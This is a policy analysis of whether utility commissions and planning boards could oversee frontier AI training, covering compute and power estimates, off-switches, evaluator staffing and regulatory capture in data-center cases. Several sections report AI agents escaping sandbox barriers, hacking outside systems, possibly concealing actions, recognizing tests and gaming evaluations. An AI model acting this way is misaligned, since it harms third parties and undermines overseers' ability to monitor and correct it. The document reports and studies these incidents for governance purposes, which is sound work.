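Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40% of that speed, or about 396 trillion. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 250 billion chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours. The chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts (kW), and its share of the server, network and cooling brings the total to about 1.4 kW. The run would therefore use about 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

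A 1 GW campus would use that much energy in about four days. A 20 MW site, the threshold size in one moratorium bill, would take 205 days.

These inputs match a real run fairly well. Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The formula gives 27 million H100-hours for that model. Meta reported about 31 million, so the estimate is about 13% too low, which is close enough here.

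Newer chips need less energy for the same number of operations. Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, performs about 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, a format that stores each number less precisely. The table assumes 3.3 kW per Rubin chip, including overheads, and keeps utilization at 40%.

| Chip and format | Energy for 10^26 operations | Time at 1 GW | Time at 20 MW | Site needed to finish in 90 days |
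|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 98 GWh | 4.1 days | 205 days | 46 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 57 GWh | 2.4 days | 119 days | 27 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 13 GWh | 13 hours | 27 days | 6 MW |

The 8-bit row understates the energy needed, because some parts of training still need 16-bit numbers and chips rarely reach the same share of their top speed at lower precision. Reinforcement learning also tends to use chips less efficiently, and at 10% utilization every energy figure in the table would be four times as high. But the legal thresholds count operations regardless of number format, so a developer using 8-bit numbers reaches 10^26 with much less electricity.

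Even the 46 MW site in the H100 row is within the range Nichols gives for older cloud data centers, so looking for giant buildings may not be a reliable way to find frontier training. A size rule strict enough to catch every run of 10^26 operations would also cover many buildings that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

The spread between the rows also makes metered power less useful as a limit on training. A 20 MW site running all year uses about 175 GWh. That would be enough for about 1.8 × 10^26 operations on H100s, or about 1.3 × 10^27 on Rubin chips at 8 bits. An inspector would have to know which chips the site used, and couldn't learn that from the power bill.

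### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably fewer (Kaplan, 2026). The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification on X cited in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

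Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so fast that total operations have become a poor guide to what a model can do. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports the same article's stronger prediction that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

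If most of a leading lab's models used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, each of those models needed less than 98 GWh by the H100 estimate. In principle, a data center of under 50 MW could have trained any one of them in three months. The campuses now in dispute before planning boards are 20 times larger.

Compute thresholds have problems too, though lawmakers can fix them more easily. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, uses the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* defines a "frontier developer" as any company that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold, so a lab with one such model keeps its duties as a company. But the bill requires a transparency report only for a frontier model, and a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not count as one. The summary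 lists a Commerce Department power to raise the threshold by rule, but none to lower it. Kaplan's figures suggest that the threshold will need to fall.

Anthropic has urged a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026, as 机器之心 notes. David Sacks objects that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses that number, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is fair for a rule based on compute alone, because each year more companies will be able to reach 10^25 operations. A lawmaker can soften the problem by adding a test of the company's revenue or spending, but a site regulator has no equivalent fix. With H100s, a 5 MW site could perform 10^25 operations in under three months, but a local rule that covered every 5 MW computer room would also cover hospitals and universities.

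Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that it is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that the next and larger pretraining run might take about 1.5 × 10^27. If so, finishing in 90 days on Rubin chips at 16 bits would take about 400 MW, which few sites in the country could supply. These are one commentator's guesses, but they suggest that energy regulators would have the most influence when a developer wants to train a much larger model than any before it, and soon. That influence shrinks as algorithms improve and other developers learn to get the same result with less computation.

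A larger run also does not always produce a more capable model. Kaplan compares three older Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Reinforcement learning can raise ability substantially without any change in that first stage. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that labs use pretraining loss to set common limits. Senior scientists at the two companies therefore disagree about which internal measurement to trust, and both have far better data than a utility's load forecast.

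### Compute as a research budget

Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is the best defense of using energy and land regulators. The run that produces a finished model follows a great deal of other computing. Researchers test ideas on smaller models, use existing models to write training data, and repeatedly run reinforcement learning with different tasks. Some improvements, such as better ways to divide work among chips, can only be tested on a large number of chips at once. Discovering the algorithmic improvements that let a model be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations also took a lot of computing.

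On this view, a developer with only a 46 MW building could fit a single training run in it but would run few experiments and fall behind. Regulators that approved fewer campuses would slow the whole research program, including the search for more efficient training methods. The labs' behavior supports this view, since they would be unlikely to sign contracts for gigawatts if a few dozen megawatts were enough to compete.

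Part of that demand, however, comes from customers, since serving a popular model to millions of people also takes a lot of computing. This makes it hard for regulators to target training specifically. When a commission turns down a campus, the developer decides what to give up. It could limit customers' use to protect its research, or keep serving paying customers and delay experiments, including safety experiments. The commission has no say in that choice and would probably never find out what the company chose. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so general limits on data centers would mostly affect companies that are not training frontier models.

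Control of power and land therefore gives regulators some control over the pace of AI development across the industry over several years, but very little over what any particular company trains next. Whether slowing everyone down would make AI safer is a separate question.

### Capacity already built and runs split between sites

A permit system for new campuses also wouldn't cover the large stock of computing capacity that already exists. If OpenAI used all 1.7 million of its H100-equivalents for one run at 40% utilization, the run would pass 10^26 operations in about 41 hours. OpenAI would never do this, because it has customers to serve, but it could set aside a tenth of its capacity and reach the same total in under three weeks without any new planning approval.

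That existing stock can gain computing power without expanding. An operator that replaces H100s with Rubin chips in the same building, on the same grid connection, gets 1.7 times as many 16-bit operations from each unit of electricity, or up to 7.5 times as many if it also switches to 8-bit operations. If the power demand and the outside of the building stay the same, the new chips may need no zoning or utility approval. A limit in megawatts therefore allows more computation with every generation of hardware, unless it is regularly updated.

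A developer can also split a training run across several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centers. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because separate groups of machines can attempt tasks independently and send back only the results. If a law applied only to sites above 20 MW, a developer could get 190 MW from ten 19 MW sites without any of them being covered. Few companies would split a run just to avoid a light paperwork requirement, but being refused permission to build would give them a much stronger reason to do it.

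Regulators could respond by adding up all the capacity that one developer uses. They would need to know who rents what in every state, but a commission in Indiana has no power to demand the tenant list of a data center in Texas. A body with national authority over the developer would have to calculate the total, which would still leave out capacity abroad.

### Years, hours and seconds

The site's permit may have been issued years before a model does something alarming. At that point, officials can only interrupt the power.

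Texas has gone further than most states in preparing to cut power to large customers. Its Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, generally covers customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off remotely when the grid operator orders emergency outages. In an emergency the operator can also have large sites reduce their load or switch to backup generators.

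New Texas campuses would therefore have the equipment needed for an AI off switch. The law lets the grid operator disconnect a campus during an electricity shortage, but not because of what a model is doing. An emergency could easily shut down a harmless site, while a dangerous training run could continue whenever there is enough electricity.

Cutting the power would be a crude way to stop a run, because it would also shut down everything else on the circuit, including services that other tenants' customers rely on. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training in case of hardware faults, so a company that wanted to resist could usually resume from the last copy, at the same site or a different one, after losing some hours of work. Disconnection is mainly useful as a last resort against a developer that refuses to obey any other order.

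Developers can act much faster and more precisely. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all work in which the company's research models generate output, including the attempts they make during reinforcement learning. It can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output stops if the system fails. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the shutoff is built into the shared machinery that runs the models, so researchers do not each have to write a stop function. The 35-second delay occurs because earlier permissions are stored temporarily, and OpenAI is working to cut it to zero.

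The figure applies to a model's output. Stopping pretraining is a different operation, because a model only takes in text at that stage and has no output to halt. OpenAI also owns the switch, and no public official can press it. Still, a halt system of this kind can stop one job and leave the neighboring ones running, which a substation circuit breaker cannot do.

Companies can also delay a single planned run. 机器之心 reports that on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Its other work could continue. No infrastructure regulator could have ordered that delay, because none could have known the run was planned.

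A fast switch helps only if somebody decides to use it. On September 20, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its AI agents working on a training task found a gap in the barriers around it. The agent used the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job 2.5 hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞, and then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. Its staff could read the agent's activity and knew what the task was supposed to involve, while a utility engineer watching the same campus would have seen only a normal load.

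## Could utility commissions and planning boards judge AI risk?

Even if a law gave a utility commission full access to a developer's internal records, the commission would still have to interpret them. Full-time specialists at AI companies and a few nonprofits do this work, and they are often unsure of their conclusions.

### What a safety judgment requires

Judging a model's risk usually starts with what it can do. Evaluators give it tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and measure how far it gets. The results can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a safety assessment published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

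Testing can also do harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that specializes in such testing, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a simulated hacking exercise with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since changed its standard practice on internet access. A planning board that hired a contractor to run such tests would need someone who could tell whether the contractor had contained them.

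A reviewer of safeguards has to check where they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. An inspector who had read only a description of the filters would have had no reason to suspect this gap.

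Finding the relevant records is hard even for the company that owns them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In August, staff collecting material for an outside evaluator found a fourth case in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

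### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of frontier models. In October it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. That part is more than 60 pages long. Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot do much harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from most of the remaining misalignment. It also has to argue that it has thought of the main ways things could go wrong. A reviewer must judge how likely each claim is to be true, and how much of the conclusion would still hold if one were false.

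Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

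Their reason for thinking the risk is low no longer applies when the developer trains a more capable model, which is a problem for an agency that approves a site only once.

Evaluators now get more access than this. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk team. They also have company hardware and workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

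But access to a company's data does not guarantee a clear answer. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

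Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A commissioner who read the public version would therefore see METR's conclusions without much of the evidence for them.

Outside review can still improve a company's work. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them. The reviewers had to understand the argument well enough to identify what was missing.

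### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three researchers investigate on its premises, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. They spent six days there over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the seven questions they agreed to answer:

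- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the design of the test contribute to their behavior?

A utility regulator would recognize some of this work, because investigating a power failure also requires establishing a sequence of events, but working out why an AI system decided to hide something would be new to them.

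The team could not read all of its transcripts, which numbered about 1,300 and were mostly extremely long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis, with roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Sol made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. Some of the agents in the attack had also been running on Sol, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis.

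The investigation did not cover several questions, including how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and whether its planned fixes would work. A regulator deciding whether to let the company continue would need answers to all of them. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

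### Who works at a commission or a planning board

Mitnick's *8,126 Staff*, an older count from the trade magazine *Public Utilities Fortnightly*, found 8,126 employees at 51 state utility commissions, an average of 159 each. California had 940 and Rhode Island had 10. The smallest figures exaggerate the differences, because states such as Rhode Island and Utah leave much of the analysis to a separate agency. New York had 469 staff in Mitnick's count and about 500 in 2024, when New York Focus' *New York’s Energy Transition Faces a Staffing Shortage* (2024) reported that the department's duties had grown while its resources had barely increased. Its work includes inspecting gas pipelines and answering customer complaints.

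Most utility commissions are already short of staff for their energy work, according to *The Affordability and Climate Agendas Run Through State Regulators*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists. Utilities start most proceedings and choose when to file, and they have more lawyers, engineers and data than the staff who check their proposals. A legislative review in Texas found that the state's commission needed more staff to analyze utility data independently. Wisconsin's commission recently won approval for 23 new posts, but it needs them to review power plants and transmission lines. RMI, an energy research group, also describes growing workloads, based on interviews with experts.

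Drawing on its interviews at utility commissions, NYU's Center on Technology Policy is more hopeful about what they can contribute to AI policy, and calls them potentially "important partners" for people who work in the field. But it expects those people to bring the AI expertise to the hearings, and to apply it to the trade-offs of building data centers. Good advice on those trade-offs would not help a commissioner decide whether a model is hiding what it can do.

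In North Dakota, where a power cooperative was planning to supply a data center of up to 280 MW, commissioners said they were monitoring such projects but had no direct oversight of them, Broadband Breakfast reports. *Beyond Algorithms*, Castaneda's paper about AI for utility regulators, begins by explaining what AI is and then covers how it could help them with reviews and research. That is a sensible place for most of its readers to start, but it is much more basic than METR's work testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

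Planning boards have even less capacity to judge AI risk than utility commissions. A typical board has five to nine appointed residents, often unpaid, who meet once or twice a month. A city gives its board professional planners, while a rural township may rely on a consultant. Saline Township has only about 2,000 residents.

### Hearings and expert witnesses

A defender of infrastructure regulators can fairly answer that commissions routinely settle technical disputes without being experts themselves. Commissioners who couldn't design a reactor can still rule on whether a nuclear plant's cost overruns were reasonable. In the process Glosser describes, the parties use discovery to demand information about a utility's filing, outside groups submit testimony against it, and a court can review the decision.

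Hearings would have an advantage over METR's arrangements. METR needs companies' permission to get access, whereas a commission can compel the parties before it to produce documents and can question witnesses under oath. It can also issue protective orders that let the parties' experts examine trade secrets without making them public.

The utility, not the AI developer, normally appears before the commission, and a commission can skip the trial-like hearing, as Michigan's did for Saline. Hiring experts to challenge the utility also costs money. FAS counts 16 states that have authorized programs to reimburse outside groups for taking part, but only eight that run one.

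Commissions' record on data centers' electricity bills is also discouraging. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) reviewed nearly 50 commission proceedings on data center rates and questioned utilities' assurances that other customers are not paying for data centers. Part of the problem is that some of the contracts are secret. If commissions struggle to establish who pays for a substation, they will probably do worse at judging AI risk, which is new to everyone involved.

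Adversarial hearings also work best when both sides accept the same methods. Two accountants may disagree about a utility's costs, but they start from the same books and much the same rules. AI safety has no equivalent yet. Cotra (2026), who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to game them. Two honest experts could therefore disagree about the same model, and a commission would have no accepted test for choosing between them.

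Utility commissions may also be too slow to judge AI models. A contested rate case often takes most of a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model under review.

### Hiring, borrowing or not judging at all

Commissions could hire AI specialists. To build energy expertise, FAS suggests fellowships, fees on large customers such as data centers, and shared expert hubs that commissions could use at little or no cost. The same methods could pay for AI staff, and a small fee on a $44 billion campus would cover many salaries.

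Finding the people would be harder. METR has six staff embedded at Anthropic alone. If each of the 51 commissions wanted a team of that size for each of the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI, they would need 1,530 specialists, almost a fifth of all the staff Mitnick counted. In practice only states with frontier campuses would hire such teams, but even ten states would need 300 specialists, most of whom would repeat one another's work.

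A shared hub is the most practical version of this idea because it would avoid the repetition. But the commissions would then all rely on one central team's judgment, and that team would do most of the work of an AI licensing authority.

A certificate condition would instead leave the judgment to an expert agency. That agency would still need a standard to certify against, and Cotra's point about unsettled methods applies to it just as much. For now, the agency could more honestly certify that a developer had completed certain tests and admitted outside reviewers than that the developer's models were safe.

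### Does CAISI have the staff?

CAISI is the obvious candidate for that expert agency. It already tests frontier models, which no utility commission could do.

It is much less clear whether the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has enough people. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in fiscal year 2024, while Britain started what became AISI with £100 million. If each investigation used as many computing credits as METR's did at OpenAI, $10 million would cover the AI analysis for 25 investigations and leave nothing for salaries. Developers can supply credits for free, as OpenAI did, but a regulator might not want to depend on them.

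A team of six at each of the five developers would take 30 specialists, which a single federal office could plausibly recruit. The office would need more specialists to run its own tests, investigate incidents and follow new developers. CAISI has the right kind of expertise, but it could not keep every frontier developer under continuous review on a budget like its predecessor's.

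## Would economic-development interests capture these regulators?

Even with plenty of AI experts, energy and land-use regulators could put economic development ahead of public safety. Data centers bring construction work, tax revenue and utility profits, and many of the officials who approve them want those things for their districts. If lawmakers told these officials to enforce AI safety rules too, they might enforce them weakly to keep a project from going elsewhere. Scholars call this regulatory capture, in which an agency's decisions are steered toward an interest group and away from the public it serves.

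### Why small groups beat large ones

The classic explanation of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea is still associated with him.

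Stigler reasoned that a voter who would lose a few dollars from a policy has little reason to spend time studying it, while a company that would gain millions has a strong reason to. Elections are also infrequent and cover every issue at once. If a politician turns down ten large industries, those industries will work to elect someone more willing to help them, and most of the voters who benefited will never notice. Small industries often can't afford this kind of politics, but he made an exception for those concentrated in a thinly populated political district. A $44 billion campus in a rural township fits that exception.

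The voters in Stigler's theory would overlook AI risk. If someone used a model trained in Louisiana to make a weapon, the victims could live anywhere. Louisiana's residents bear a small share of that danger, but they get most of the local jobs and tax revenue.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. Trucks competed best over short distances, and states with short average rail hauls tended to set stricter limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. The length of rail hauls, road quality and the number of trucks on farms together explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

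### What counts as evidence of capture

The truck limits fit the railroads' interests, but that doesn't prove that the railroads caused them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that Stigler and many later economists inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Almost any rule helps somebody, so a researcher who goes looking for winners will find some. Their definition of capture therefore requires that regulation repeatedly move away from the public interest and toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should:

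- offer an account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry wanted this shift and did enough to plausibly cause an appreciable part of it.

Defining the public interest is hard, and Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that researchers could take it from the statutes that legislators have passed.

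Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new agency. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public still benefits overall. They expect weak capture to be fairly common.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to take the railroads' view more and more as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter for decades as proof of capture, but it only shows what one lawyer predicted.

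### How development interests reach officials

The most obvious channel for capture is the promise of jobs and tax revenue, which a mayor or governor can announce long before anyone knows how many jobs will last. States often add incentives. Meta's campus in Louisiana is receiving $3.3 billion in tax breaks, according to *Commission rules Meta can withhold critical data center information* (2026) from the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group that opposes Meta in the case. Once officials have committed that much, refusing the project over AI safety would mean admitting that their deal was a mistake.

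Developers also ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before revealing who they are or what they want to build, because publicity can raise land prices and alert competitors. But an official who has signed can't freely consult constituents or outside experts, and residents may learn of a project only after the main terms are settled. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, signed such an agreement with Meta, according to WBHM's *Tracked changes* (2026). A planning official under a similar agreement who wanted to ask CAISI about a future tenant's safety record might be unable to name the tenant.

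Utilities have a more direct stake, which gives them good reason to argue for a data center before the commission. A regulated utility earns a return on the money its shareholders invest in power plants and lines, so a customer that needs new plants also creates new profits. Louisiana allows one of its utilities, Cleco, a return of 9.7%, a rate at which $1 billion of shareholders' money would earn $97 million in its first year.

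Chambers of commerce, which are private business groups, recruit projects as well. In Memphis the chamber was the one to announce the deal.

### xAI in Memphis

In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, would turn a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis into Colossus, a data center for training its Grok models. Officials had negotiated under nondisclosure agreements, and several city council members first heard of the project when the public did.

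No single body decided whether Memphis should host xAI's data center. The city's utility agreed to supply power, and in November 2024 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned power company, approved 150 MW. xAI ran gas turbines at the site before it had a permit for them. The Shelby County Health Department, which was responsible for air permits, permitted 15 turbines in July 2025.

That same month xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at rival labs criticized the company for it. The health department had no legal reason to consider this.

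xAI placed turbines for its second campus, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators' emails showed 59 turbines without permits, about twice as many as the company had admitted to (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles are Black.

The NAACP sued over the Southaven turbines under the Clean Air Act. In October 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to declare that the government could end the suit (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). The judge has since refused to dismiss the case (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Neighbors of the Memphis site have also filed a federal class action (Akers, *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis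 xAI data center*). The two-year fight over Colossus has mostly been about permits and pollution (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*).

### Meta and Entergy before the Louisiana commission

In October 2024 the utility Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three gas units, totaling 2,262 MW, and a high-voltage line to serve "a single customer". The customer was Laidley, a Meta subsidiary planning the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish.

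The review was more than a formality. According to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's transcript (2025), it included 66 sets of formal information requests and a three-day hearing with about 100 exhibits. Entergy and the commission's staff reached a settlement that Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association also signed. The settlement let the commission review construction costs later and expressly withheld approval of Entergy's contracts with Meta.

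The commission voted on August 20, 2025. The vote was originally set for October, and opponents wanted to keep that date, but Entergy had asked for an earlier one. Opponents raised concerns about grid reliability, environmental risk and other customers having to pay, S&P Global reports. Davante Lewis, the only commissioner to vote no, asked why Entergy had not sought competing bids for the plants, according to The Lens. Foster Campbell, whose district includes the site, spoke about jobs and about parishes "poorer than Appalachia". None of these arguments concerned what Meta planned to train at Hyperion.

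A year later, reporters obtained the Word file of the motion that the commission's lawyer had read out as Campbell's. Larry Hand, Entergy's vice president for regulatory and public affairs, had written it and emailed it to Campbell two days before the vote. WBHM found that the official text matched Hand's draft almost word for word, including a passage about Campbell's career. Hand had also drafted a March 2025 motion about a power line for a Hyundai steel mill. In that motion, he changed "maintaining affordable rates" to "ensuring cost-based, affordable rates". Daniel Tait of the Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors utilities, said the added words could decide a later court case over who pays, because courts tend to defer to commissions.

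Entergy has now applied to build seven more gas plants. In April 2026 the commission fast-tracked the application, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Louisiana Regulators Fast-Track Proposal Tripling Number of Gas Plants* (2026). The ten plants together could generate about 7.5 gigawatts, more than six times the peak demand of New Orleans.

In July an administrative law judge ordered Meta to hand over its evidence on investment, permanent jobs and expected electricity demand. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Transparency Win* (2026) reports that days later Meta announced it would more than double the campus. Meta argued that its methods for producing the figures were trade secrets. On August 12 the commission voted three to one to overrule the judge, with Lewis again opposed and Campbell absent. WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026) confirms that the disputed material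 included evidence for Meta's power needs.

The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on December 16. Opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

The August decision is a bad sign for enforcing AI safety through this commission. Electricity demand is central to the commission's ordinary work, yet the commission let Meta withhold the supporting evidence. It would have even less reason to insist on seeing the results of Meta's model tests.

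### OpenAI's campus in Saline Township

Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, supported the Saline project, as did DTE and the developer, Related Digital. The township board initially opposed it, voting 4–1 in September 2025 against rezoning the farmland. Related Digital and the landowners promptly sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use.

The township settled within weeks. The agreement let the project proceed with limits on noise and water use, and the developer promised about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other community needs. In December the state commission granted DTE's request to approve its contracts without a trial-like hearing. The state's attorney general has since appealed.

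By the time the commission voted, everyone involved knew that OpenAI would use the campus. Officials could have asked how OpenAI secured its model weights or tested its models, but the law did not require them to, and they bargained over noise, water, farmland and electricity costs instead. Some residents may well have raised AI risk in public comments, here or in the other two cases, but it was not among the main reasons officials gave for their decisions.

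### Do these cases amount to capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test gives a different answer for each case.

| Case | Public interest as the law describes it | Movement away from it | Industry's intent and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis and Southaven | Air permits that protect public health | Turbines ran without permits | The company wanted power fast; little direct evidence that it steered the air regulators |
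| Louisiana | Reliable service at "just and reasonable" rates | Disputed on cost; clearer on withheld evidence | An Entergy executive wrote a commissioner's motion |
| Saline Township | Local zoning rules; fair electricity rates | The board reversed itself; the commission skipped a full hearing | An open lawsuit and a formal request from DTE |

Louisiana comes closest to meeting the test. The public interest benchmark there is the Louisiana Public Service Commission's own description of its duty, and Hand's email is much better evidence than Olney's letter because it shows a utility executive acting on a pending decision and getting the intended words into the official record.

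But it doesn't show that the email changed the vote. Campbell also gave a long speech of his own in favor of the project and would probably have voted yes without Hand's draft. The effect on other customers is disputed. Entergy (2026) says Meta will pay its full cost of service and help deliver at least $2.65 billion in benefits to customers. Earthjustice counters in *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* that all customers will pay more than half a billion dollars for transmission built for Meta, and could be left paying for the gas plants if the data center closes early. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* that one of the first three plants is already over its original budget.

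The August vote is more troubling than the ghostwritten motion because the withheld evidence would help show who is right. Weak capture seems likely in Louisiana, though these facts don't prove it. The other two cases have simpler explanations. The air regulators may have been slow, or unsure how the law treats temporary turbines, and Saline Township backed down when faced with an expensive lawsuit.

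None of the three bodies was captured with respect to AI safety, because none had a duty to protect it, but the cases help predict what would happen if lawmakers added that duty. Utilities and developers would have the same contacts, and a strong reason to argue that a safety condition would send jobs to another state. The public would also find it harder to notice a weak decision. Customers see their electricity bills every month, but a poor safety plan that an official had accepted might go unnoticed until something went wrong.

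### When residents push back

Developers don't always win. Stigler's theory even helps explain why, because a row of gas turbines does large, concentrated harm to the people next door, which gives them good reason to organize. Louisiana landowners who say Entergy has threatened to take land for Meta's power lines are suing the commission over its sped-up approvals (Hawkins 2026, *Entergy wants their land for Meta’s power lines*). In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue. That November, Georgia voters angry about rising power bills replaced two members of the state's utility commission by wide margins. New York's pause on data centers shows that such pressure can lead to statewide restrictions.

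These examples are evidence that growth interests don't control every regulator. A commissioner in Georgia now has an obvious reason to fear approving too much, and Saline Township's board said no before it was sued.

However, the pressure is mostly about bills, water, noise and secrecy, and it tends to ease when a developer deals with those complaints. Saline's settlement can fairly compensate the township for some of the burden of a huge building, but it does not make OpenAI's models safer.

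Local opposition may also push projects to places with less capacity to review them. A developer blocked near a large city can look for a poorer, more rural county, where its taxes would matter more and fewer people live close enough to object.

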